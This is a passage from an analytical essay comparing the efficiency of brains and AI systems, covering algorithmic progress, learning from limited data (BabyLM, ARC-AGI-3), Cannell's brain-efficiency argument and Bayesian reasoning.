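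AlphaEvolve's practical benefit to Google's own AI came from a different improvement, a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made one important operation 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Gemini models by 1 percent.

Some later gains were much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up its models of molecular forces about fourfold. Google is offering the system to businesses, and its report doesn't describe how well the original programs had been tuned. That matters because a fourfold gain on a neglected program is much easier to get than a 1 percent gain on one that experts have worked on for years.

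Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent, so some well-studied problems still have room for improvement. But AlphaEvolve needs a program to score every attempt, so it can't be used for tasks that require manual experiments.

### What proofs say about the minimum

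For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved that no method of a certain kind can use fewer than a given number of steps. Sorting a list by comparing pairs of items is a good example. A thousand items can be in 1,000! different orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can tell at most 2^k orders apart. Finding the right order every time therefore takes at least

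log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 comparisons.

Bubble sort, a simple early method, can need 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. Quicksort, which followed within a few years, needs about 11,000 on average. No method that sorts by comparing pairs of items can reduce that average by as much as a third.

The proof doesn't cover methods that work without comparing items. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can go through the list once and count how many pupils got each mark, which takes about a thousand steps.

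For multiplication, the known limits are much weaker. Any method for multiplying two n-digit numbers has to read all the digits, so the steps must grow at least in proportion to n. Many computer scientists suspect that n × log n is the best possible, but nobody has proved it. The product of two matrices with n rows and n columns has n² entries, so the work can't grow more slowly than n². Nobody knows whether any method can reach that rate (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) reported another improvement for very large matrices. No proof rules out cutting the 12.2 billion multiplications in the example above by another factor of 100.

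Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the number of operations that general reasoning requires. A proof would need an exact definition of the task, and "reason as well as a good scientist" is far too vague. It would also have to cover every possible program, including kinds nobody has thought of. The claim that the brain is close to this minimum therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

### How often algorithms improve

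Multiplication may be unusual. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 algorithm families, each made up of the known methods for one problem. About half had improved little or not at all. For moderately large problems, between 30 and 43 percent had improved at least as much as computer hardware had over the same period, and 14 percent had improved enough to change what people could use them for.

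This record doesn't fully support either side. A person who picks a task at random can't count on finding a much faster method, but very large gains aren't rare. Some algorithm families may not have improved because their first method was already close to the minimum number of steps, and others because few people looked for a better one.

Michael Hippke estimated in *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020) that Stockfish, a modern chess program, running on a 486, an ordinary desktop chip of 1994, could play as well as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He put the gain from better software at about a factor of 100.

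The 486 also appears to need far less computing than a chess champion's brain. A chip running at 100 megahertz performs roughly 100 million simple instructions a second, while Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, ten million times as much. Most of a champion's brain is doing other things, but even if only a thousandth of it works on the game, the chip does the same job with about a ten-thousandth of the computation.

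Chess therefore supports premise 3 with an example of a method that takes fewer steps than the brain's, if Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right. But it is weak evidence that general reasoning could also be done in fewer steps, because chess has fixed rules and a small board, and programmers spent decades tuning software that can do nothing else.

### Estimates for language models

Language models cover a much wider range of subjects. Researchers measure algorithmic progress in these models by how much less compute developers need each year to train one to a given level of performance.

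In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given result on standard tests of text prediction about every eight months, a reduction of nearly threefold each year. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger networks and more data.

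In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a higher estimate of about a sixfold gain a year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. In the same month, MIRI estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain a year for catching up with existing models, based on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any before them.

| Estimate | Gain in one year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
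| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 27 times |
| Epoch AI | 6 times | 216 times |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | About 4,100 times |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 216,000 times |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after their main training, while MIRI's scores also reflect later training that makes a model better at answering questions and solving problems. Catching up is also easier than being first, because later developers know what is possible and can copy published methods. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, in which case some of the saving comes from computing another developer has already done.

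In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned what such rates mean. The 2024 study implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency the models lost. Together with others from the literature, these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

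Most of the remaining gain came from one design change. Older language models often used LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Current ones use transformers, which can compare all the words in a passage with one another at once. Gundlach's team found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. After allowing for this, they could account for a total gain of about 6,900 times.

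The pattern resembles Karatsuba's method, which saves less than half the digit products for four-digit numbers but about 94 percent for thousand-digit ones. Because of this pattern, a rate such as "three times a year" describes progress at the scale of the largest models, and a developer with little hardware would have gained much less. Premises 2 and 3 are linked because some better methods help only those who already have a lot of computing power.

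### A gain over older AI may not be a gain over the brain

All these figures compare AI with earlier AI. If the language models of 2012 were a million times less efficient than a brain, a 22,000-fold improvement would still leave their successors about 45 times less efficient.

Machines still seem to be catching up with the brain. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a brain does by age 32, using Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Treating Grok 4 as equal to an educated adult overrates it in some subjects and underrates it in others, but on that assumption developers would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 500 to match the brain. That would take nearly six years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and about three and a half if it fell sixfold.

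Progress up to that point wouldn't need any method better than the brain's, because the brain already achieves that efficiency. We can't tell from the trend alone whether progress would continue afterwards. It would slow down near the brain's level if the brain's methods were close to the best possible, but otherwise it could pass that level without any visible change in the trend.

### The case that the brain's circuits are near-optimal

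Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's circuits are close to the best possible for the tasks that mattered in evolution. He starts with how quickly people recognise what they see.

The depth of a circuit is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and it can be small even when the total amount of work is large. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a machine that adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, needs only ten rounds. People and other primates can recognise a complex scene in between a tenth of a second and a second. A group of neurons takes about ten milliseconds to collect a few pulses and pass on a result, so recognition can involve only about a dozen to a hundred steps in a row. Cannell concludes that the circuits that do this have close to the minimum depth. He extends this conclusion to the rest of the cortex because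 the visual areas seem to be general learning tissue, which can learn to process sound if it receives signals from the ears instead.

He also thinks the individual parts of the visual system are efficient. Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so the retina saves signals by sending mainly the differences. The first visual area of the cortex, called V1, picks out simple features such as edges. Artificial networks trained on natural images usually learn similar features in their first layers, and engineers often suspect a mistake when one doesn't. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains that such features work well because they let a network describe most images with only a few active units.

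Cannell's broadest argument is that AI research has converged on the brain's solutions. Networks with brain-like connections, trained on realistic images and sounds, develop several features of real brains, including separate processing streams and areas that specialise in particular categories of object. They also share some human limitations. Because evolution and engineering search for designs in very different ways, he takes this convergence as strong evidence that there is little left to find. He admits that circuit efficiency is hard to measure, but knows of no significant evidence against his view.

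Cannell also objects to counting steps at all. The usual counts ignore the work a large machine does to fetch data from memory, so a method with fewer steps may be less efficient than one that does more arithmetic but keeps its data close by, as the brain does. He calculates that a fully parallel device ten centimetres across could in principle do about 1e16 times as much as one that carries out a single instruction at a time. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in step counts, but it doesn't rule out a parallel method that needs far fewer operations than the brain's.

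### Weaknesses in that case

A small depth shows that the brain answers quickly, but not that it uses few operations. Neurons are so slow that a method with 1,000 steps in a row would take ten seconds. An animal that needed ten seconds to recognise a leopard would not survive, so such a method could not have evolved, however little total work it took.

A program can often use less memory if it has more time. To return the sine of an angle within two clock cycles, it needs an enormous table of stored answers. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer from a short formula and needs almost no memory. A computer can do a million steps in the time a neuron takes for one, so it could use methods that take many steps but little memory, which a brain is too slow to use. It could also combine these methods with a large parallel network and use each where it works best. It is unknown whether many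 parts of reasoning would benefit from this.

The brain may use far more computation to recognize an image than EfficientNet-B2, which classifies one with about 1e9 FLOP. If the whole brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, and a tenth of it works on an image for a tenth of a second, it uses 1e13 FLOP, 10,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair to the brain, because the network only chooses a label, while a person also judges distance and movement and predicts what is likely to happen next. Nobody knows how much of the difference these extra tasks explain.

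The argument from convergence has two problems. First, part of the similarity between artificial networks and the brain comes from copying. Engineers borrowed from the brain from the start, and by Cannell's own account, some of the first successful networks for learning visual features were models of V1, the brain's primary visual cortex. Second, brain-like approaches outperformed many others that researchers tried, as Cannell's supporters can point out, but they did so with the hardware and training methods available at the time.

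Two similar methods can also both be far from the best. Before 1960, schools and calculating machines around the world multiplied in much the same way, but their agreement was no evidence that the method was optimal. Evolution and neural network training both work mostly in small steps, so both can end at a local optimum. The evidence from V1 is stronger than this objection suggests, because sparse coding gives an independent reason to think V1's features are efficient. But that evidence covers only the first stage of vision in the cortex.

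The argument is weakest when it extends from vision to reasoning. Evolution has had far longer to refine vision than mathematics. General learning tissue may be excellent at learning to see and still learn a poor method for algebra, because what it learns depends on its examples and teachers. *Brain Efficiency* excludes much of this reasoning from its claim, including arithmetic with large numbers and the learned methods people use to develop theories and design algorithms. Those methods matter most for an AI that does science, so Cannell could be right about vision even if machines could reason with far fewer steps than people.

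Defenders of the brain can reply that reasoning relies on older abilities such as memory and pattern recognition. A mathematician who sees at once which approach is promising may be using the same kind of circuits as someone who recognises a face. If most of the work of reasoning is recognition of this kind, better explicit methods can improve only the remainder. For example, if recognition takes 90 percent of the operations and can't be improved, even a perfect method for the other 10 percent saves only a tenth of the total. How the work divides up in real reasoning is an open question. The division also isn't fixed, because a better explicit method can reduce how many times the basic operations are repeated, as Karatsuba's method does.

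### Would decades of searching have found the large gains already?

Some sceptics accept that better algorithms exist but think researchers have already found most of the important ones. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, gives the example of sorting, where the largest gains came early, between bubble sort and quicksort, and later methods such as Timsort (2002) were only slightly better. The essay attributes recent gains in AI partly to early researchers not being trained to write efficient software, leaving easy improvements for others. In the discussion that followed, the writer added that convolutional networks have existed since the 1980s, and that 40 years of work should have uncovered any huge remaining potential.

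Sorting is a favourable example for this view, because quicksort was already within a third of a proven minimum. Language models have no proven minimum, and by Gundlach's account their biggest gain came only in 2017, with the transformer, some three decades after the first convolutional networks. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so researchers with the computers of the 1980s might have tried it and seen little benefit. A long search on small computers is therefore weak evidence about which methods work best on large ones.

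The search has also been much less thorough than its length suggests, because the field was small for most of those decades and researchers could not test ideas on large networks until recently. AI systems can now help with the search, although AlphaEvolve's result on 4×4 matrices suggests that some well-explored problems have only small gains left.

The essay calls its point about algorithms the weakest of its five arguments. One commenter replied that people prove better learning methods exist, because they learn from far fewer examples than language models do. The author agreed that researchers will probably find a method that needs less data, but warned that the comparison may overstate how well the brain learns, because evolution could have done part of its learning in advance.

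## Learning from less data

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The brain seems further ahead of machines in sample efficiency than in any other kind of efficiency in the dispute. Five-year-olds can hold a conversation after hearing at most tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. If people learn from so little because the brain's way of learning is nearly the best possible, premise 3 fails for data, and machines could surpass people only by taking in more data.

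The size of the brain's advantage depends on what counts as data. Brains need thousands of times fewer words than language models. But a child's eyes take in more information than a large model is trained on, and at least one machine can now work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

### Words heard and words read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated how many words people have taken in at different ages. Children surrounded by talk hear about a million words a month, while those who hear the least hear about 100,000. Someone who reads two or three books a week takes in around 10 million more words a year. For language models, he cited training sets of 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, a trillion for Chinchilla and, according to a leak, 3.6 trillion for another company's model.

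Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts the average word at two tokens, so 3.6 trillion tokens come to about 1.8 trillion words.

| Person | Words heard or read | The model read |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 300,000 times as many |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 30,000 times |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 60,000 times |
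| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 4,500 times |

Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the gap may be wider for the newest models. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, reports that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words, close to the figure above.

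These ratios exaggerate the brain's lead somewhat, because people and language models don't end up with the same skills. A five-year-old can't summarise a contract or write a program. Frank also points out that researchers test language models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. The well-read adult is a fairer comparison, although some of a large model's training text covers languages and facts that no single person knows. That extra material is unlikely to explain a factor of 4,500. Children who hear the least speech still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so people can manage with far less language than the well-read adult gets.

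### Counting what children see

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Cannell includes vision in *Brain Efficiency* by assuming that people take in about five glances a second. Each glance has about a million pixels, which compress to roughly 100,000 bits, so the eyes supply about 500,000 bits a second. He counts a word of text as ten bits. The table uses these figures and assumes that people are awake two-thirds of the time.

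| Learner | Bits from language | Bits including vision |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 6e8 | 5e13 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 4e9 | 2e14 |
| Model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens | 1.8e13 | 1.8e13 |

By this count, the five-year-old has had about three times as much data as the model, and the 20-year-old more than ten times as much, so the brain does not learn from less data than the model.

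But bits from the eyes are much less useful than bits of text. Most of them repeat what the child saw a second earlier, and a child learns very little from an hour of looking at the same kitchen. People who are born blind also learn to talk and reason without any of this data, so it can't be essential. Vision probably helps in a way that a count of bits doesn't measure. A child who hears "cup" while looking at a cup has most of what the word means, whereas a language model has to infer the meaning from how people use the word in millions of sentences.

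Pictures allow a more direct comparison. ImageNet is a collection of about a million labelled photographs, and a common test is whether the right label is among a learner's five best guesses. According to Cannell, untrained people pass on about 75 percent of the pictures and trained people on up to 95 percent. By 2021, networks that used all the labels reached about 99 percent. Others, first trained on unlabelled pictures, matched the trained people with only a tenth of the labels, about 100 per category. A person would need about 40 hours to look through that many pictures once. Cannell concludes that machines have arguably caught up with the brain in vision.

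Cannell mentions that a convolutional network applies the same connections to every part of a picture, so anything it learns about edges in one corner works everywhere else. Neurons can't easily share connections like this, so each part of the visual cortex has to learn from its own input. Cannell treats this as a handicap for the brain that makes the comparison less direct. Sharing connections is also a small example of what premise 3 claims, a method brains can't use for learning more from the same data.

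### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

If the problem is that developers have never needed to use less data, they should make progress once they try. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on a limited amount of text. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, set limits of 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another, and supplied text modelled on what children hear. A child who hears a million words a month reaches 10 million before turning one and 100 million at about eight. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes two aims: to find training methods that need less data, and to make experiments on models more informative about people.

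Many of the tests concern grammar. One of them, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model scores a point for each pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have tried many ways to learn more from limited text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes one entry that reordered the training sentences by difficulty and another that gave its model practice in working out grammatical structure. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks among models limited to 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and adapted which words it hid as it trained. Other strong entries combined filling in words with predicting the next one.

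These models are still well behind young children. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that even the most impressive entries it considered could not produce or understand basic questions, which children can do by age two. The entries also had not mastered open-ended writing, the ability that makes large models so striking.

Frank suggests that children may need less language because they also see and touch things and take part in conversations with adults who simplify their speech. BabyLM has tried versions of both ideas, with one track that let models learn from other kinds of data besides text and another that let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that, by 2025, no entry using other kinds of data had beaten the organisers' own baseline models, and no interactive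 entry had beaten the best text-only ones.

This is only weak evidence against Frank's suggestions, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a parent naming the things a child is reaching for. Frank warns that even the best design might fail without good data of that kind. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* describes how some researchers now model word learning from recordings made from a child's viewpoint, but such recordings cover only a small part of what a child experiences.

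### Real moves and imagined moves

In games, researchers can count attempts. Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 4,000 games a year for ten years, or 40,000 in total. That is 11 games a day, so the estimate is probably too high. He puts AlphaGo, the first program to reach the level of human champions, at about 400,000 games.

He also claims that its successor, AlphaZero, needed only 40,000 games, the same as the professional, but he made an arithmetic error. He multiplies 100,000 training updates by 4,000 positions each and gets 4 million positions instead of 400 million. At about 100 positions a game, the correct total is 4 million games, 100 times as many as the professional. The true number could be higher or lower, because training can skip some positions and reuse others. Still, AlphaZero is not evidence that machines had matched people's sample efficiency at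 Go.

EfficientZero, a system from 2021, is a better example. Cannell reports that it reached human level at Atari video games after only two hours of play.

Cannell objects that counting only real moves leaves out most of the practice. These systems also learn from many simulated continuations of each real move, and Cannell thinks that people imagine at least ten times fewer. He adds that in two hours of play, EfficientZero simulates about as many situations as similar systems without this ability must actually experience. The brain therefore seems to learn more from each imagined move, while the machine makes up for this with speed.

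He illustrates this with a calculation. A computer's clock is about a million times faster than a neuron, so a machine that learned as much as a person in each step should get through a professional's ten years of practice in about five minutes. AlphaZero needed about 30 hours. But as Cannell says, the networks in these systems are tiny compared with a brain. A person may do far more computation to consider one move than AlphaZero does to consider a hundred, so although the brain learns more from each imagined move, it doesn't necessarily learn more per operation.

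Whether imagined moves should count depends on what is scarce. A surgeon can't practise a new operation on a thousand patients, so a machine that could rehearse it accurately a million times would have an advantage. That accuracy is hard to achieve. A Go program has the exact rules and can simulate any number of games, but nobody can simulate a patient that well.

### ARC-AGI-3

Go and Atari programs learn one game at a time, often from scratch, whereas people usually bring a lifetime of knowledge to a new problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which players bring prior knowledge to new problems. It consists of 135 small video games that no player has seen before. The games are played on a grid of coloured cells without instructions, so players must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The designers left out language, numbers and cultural symbols. Players need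 only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that they fall or bounce, and that some pursue goals.

Ten members of the public tried each game. For every level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A machine's score for a level is

(baseline actions / machine's actions)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100 percent. Only actions that affect the game count, so the time a machine spends computing between them doesn't affect its score.

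The average person would score well below 100 percent, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level and squaring the ratio penalizes detours heavily. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The choice of baseline also affects the results. Under the original rules of March 2026, which used the second-best of the ten players, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The revised paper of April uses the median and gives it 0.5 percent.

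No leading model reached 1 percent at the launch. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
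|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had explained in July why this matters. Under the official harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. It had access to past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, and the oldest moves were dropped as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it. Astra did far better with its memory intact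 and its reasoning effort set to none than with maximum effort and only its notes.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players don't forget their plans after each move. With this harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

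ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games.

So a machine can now master an unfamiliar game of this kind with less experience than a typical successful player needs, but this doesn't show that the machine has a better way of learning.

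Cannell's objection applies here too, because the score does not count imagined moves. In a separate test where Astra could run its own code, it wrote simulators and search programs for individual games, which let it try out moves without making them. The human players had no such tools. Astra also did a lot of computing in the main tests. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

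Astra may also have been trained on similar games. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 believe this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, it used the correct number-to-colour code without being given it. They deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

The games are also much simpler than most of life, with fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says nobody knows how robustly it can model new situations. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

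### Did evolution do some of the learning?

Children may learn quickly because they start with a good prior, meaning the assumptions or built-in expectations a learner has before it sees any data. Frank mentions two versions of this idea. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or their brains may be wired to pick it up very quickly.

The genome limits how much evolution can pass on in this way. Human DNA has about 3 billion positions, each with one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record:

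3e9 × 2 = 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses hold 1e15 bits, more than 160,000 times as much as the genome. Genes therefore can't set the strength of each synapse separately, especially since much of the genome serves other purposes. They can specify cell types, a rough wiring plan and the rules by which synapses change.

But 750 megabytes is plenty of room for a prior. It is slightly more information than all the words a well-read 20-year-old has heard or read, at ten bits each. The program that defines a language model and its training method would fit into a few megabytes. Even a short prior can save a huge amount of data. The rule that an edge looks the same anywhere in a picture takes a line or two to write down, and it means a convolutional network doesn't have to learn to recognise edges separately at every position.

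The comparison with machines is unfair if we want to know whether synapses follow a better learning rule than artificial networks do, because a newborn starts with the results of evolution, while a new network starts with random numbers. Olin-Ammentorp treats evolution as the slowest of several timescales on which humans learn, which also include seconds of conversation and nights of sleep. On that view, a model's training corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and the fair test is how quickly a trained model learns something new. ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, though it may favour people because it relies on basic ideas that infants may be born with.

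The comparison is fair if we only want to know whether a machine could learn from as little data as a child does. The human genome fits on a memory stick, so a prior as good as the one a child is born with can be short enough to build into a machine. Nobody knows how to write such a prior, and searching for one could take a lot of computing, though probably far less than evolution used.

Evolution also can't have prepared the brain for everything people learn, since our distant ancestors didn't play Go or write software. If people learn these skills from fewer examples than machines do, their prior must be very general, or they must be reusing older abilities such as planning a route or guessing what someone else wants.

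### Computing in place of data

Computing can make up for some missing data. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell describes an ideal learner that keeps many possible explanations in memory, checks them against each observation, and discards about half of them for every bit it receives. A learner with more computing power can check more explanations, so it may find a better one in the same data.

He argues that this leads to a particular mathematical relationship between computing and accuracy, that artificial networks already follow it, and that the brain must follow it too. He counts this as evidence that the brain is efficient. But learners that follow the same general relationship can differ by a factor of thousands, so following it is weak evidence of how close the brain or artificial networks are to the best possible.

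The brain may itself be making up for scarce data with computing. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, it does about 6e23 FLOP in 20 years. For someone who has taken in 400 million words, that is

6e23 / 4e8 = 1.5e15 FLOP per word.

Training a network takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per connection for each token, by a standard rule of thumb. GPT-3 has 175 billion connections, so its training used about 1e12 FLOP per token, or 2e12 per word. The brain does roughly 750 times as much computation for each word. Most of the brain's computation isn't for language, so the difference in language computation is much smaller. Still, the brain may need fewer words partly because it does more computation on each one.

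Recent research tests how far machines can do the same. BabyLM now limits entrants to ten passes through the text but does not limit their computing, which is why *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* uses it as a benchmark. A recursive transformer sends text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding connections. A BabyLM entrant trying to match the brain's 1.5e15 FLOP per word on 100 million words would need 1.5e23 FLOP. That is a lot for a university team but less than a hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so a large company could easily pay for the experiment.

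Other methods create more training data or keep training the model during the test. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, with a score of 24 percent. They trained a small model on artificial puzzles and then adjusted it on the few examples in each test puzzle. Small language models have been surprisingly competent after training on simple stories that a larger model wrote. This doesn't save data overall, because the larger model first had to learn from an enormous amount of text.

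### What would show that machines can learn better than brains

Children, helped by what they inherit, need thousands of times fewer words to learn language than current language models do. This proves that better methods than today's exist, if "methods" includes good priors. Developers who found them could make machines far more sample-efficient without going beyond what the brain already does.

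The evidence on language shows that the brain learns from much less data than current machines do, but not whether anything can learn better than the brain. We would expect the same evidence whether the brain were at the limit of learning efficiency or a thousand times below it.

There are some reasons to doubt that the human brain learns as much from limited data as any learner could. Pupils in the same class get the same lessons but learn at very different speeds, so most of them aren't learning as fast as a human brain can. People also forget much of what they read and have to reread it, while a computer can store a page permanently after one reading. And convolutional networks can share what they learn between connections in ways that neurons can't. We can't tell from these examples how much better than the brain a learner could be across all subjects.

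The most convincing evidence that a machine can learn more efficiently than the brain would be one that starts with no more built-in information than the genome could hold, gets the same sights, sounds and conversations as a child, and reaches the same abilities sooner. BabyLM's models are trained on only as many words as a child hears, and they still fail at things a two-year-old can do.

An easier experiment would use adults and an invented subject, perhaps an artificial language or the physics of an imaginary world. People and machines would study the same textbook and work through the same set of exercises, and researchers would measure how many exercises each needed. ARC-AGI-3 resembles this experiment, but Astra had probably already been trained on far more text than any person could read. A model that did as well as Astra with no more prior experience than a well-read adult would be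 much stronger evidence for a better way of learning.

Machines can surpass people where data is plentiful without a better way of learning. A system that learned a thousandth as much as a doctor from each case could still learn more from a hundred million patient records than any doctor does in a career. But if only 40 people have ever had a disease, the system would have just 40 cases to learn from, and learning so little from each would matter a great deal.

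## Drawing better conclusions from the same evidence

Two doctors who read the same 40 files on a rare disease can reach different conclusions, and one may be closer to the truth. Likewise, a machine might form more accurate beliefs than people do from the same facts, and Premise 3 covers this kind of improvement too. If people already draw nearly the best conclusions their evidence allows, machines could surpass them only by collecting more evidence.

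### Bayes' rule and how people apply it

Probability theory provides a standard for judging conclusions. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / [P(D | H) × P(H) + P(D | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D | not H) is their probability if it is false.

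Psychologists often test people with a problem about breast cancer screening, and *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* lists the usual numbers. One percent of the women have cancer, which is the base rate. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. The probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer is

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percent.

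The answer is easier to see in whole numbers. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. So only 8 of the roughly 103 women who test positive have cancer.

Most people guess far too high, often because they ignore the base rate. Early results were so poor that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who pioneered the study of such errors, wrote that man "is not Bayesian at all" (quoted in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*).

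Later studies have found similarly poor results. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which only 4 percent of people solved Bayesian problems stated in percentages, and 24 percent solved them when stated in counts. Medical students benefited more from counts in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, getting 7 percent of the answers right with probabilities and 45 percent with counts.

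Psychologists disagree about why counts help. One explanation is that human minds evolved to learn from events they could count, and so handle percentages poorly. Another is that counts make it obvious which groups are part of which. Habit also matters, since Weber and colleagues found that many people who received the problem in counts converted it back into percentages, which they had learned to use at school, and then got stuck.

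The error is therefore not a fixed limit of the brain. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that training improves performance with both percentages and counts, and that a small minority of people solve even the percentage version without help.

A cheap calculator can solve both versions of the problem, so a machine has an easy advantage here. But the problem supplies every number, while a doctor usually has to estimate the base rate for similar patients. If that estimate is bad, the machine's answer will be bad too, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

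### Measuring evidence in bits

Bayes' rule is simpler when probabilities are written as odds:

new odds = old odds × P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

In the screening example, the odds of cancer start at 1 to 99. A positive result is 0.80 / 0.096 ≈ 8.3 times as likely with cancer as without it, so the odds rise to 8.3 to 99, or about 1 to 12.

One bit of evidence doubles the odds. The positive test provides about three bits, because it multiplies the odds by 8.3, slightly more than 2 × 2 × 2. Raising the odds from 1:99 to even takes 6.6 bits. A second positive test would raise the probability of cancer to 41 percent and a third to 85 percent, if the tests' errors were independent. Repeating the same test often repeats the same mistake, in which case the later results add much less evidence.

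Bits also measure how much information it takes to find the right hypothesis among many. Singling out one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely hypotheses takes 20 bits, or 20 yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

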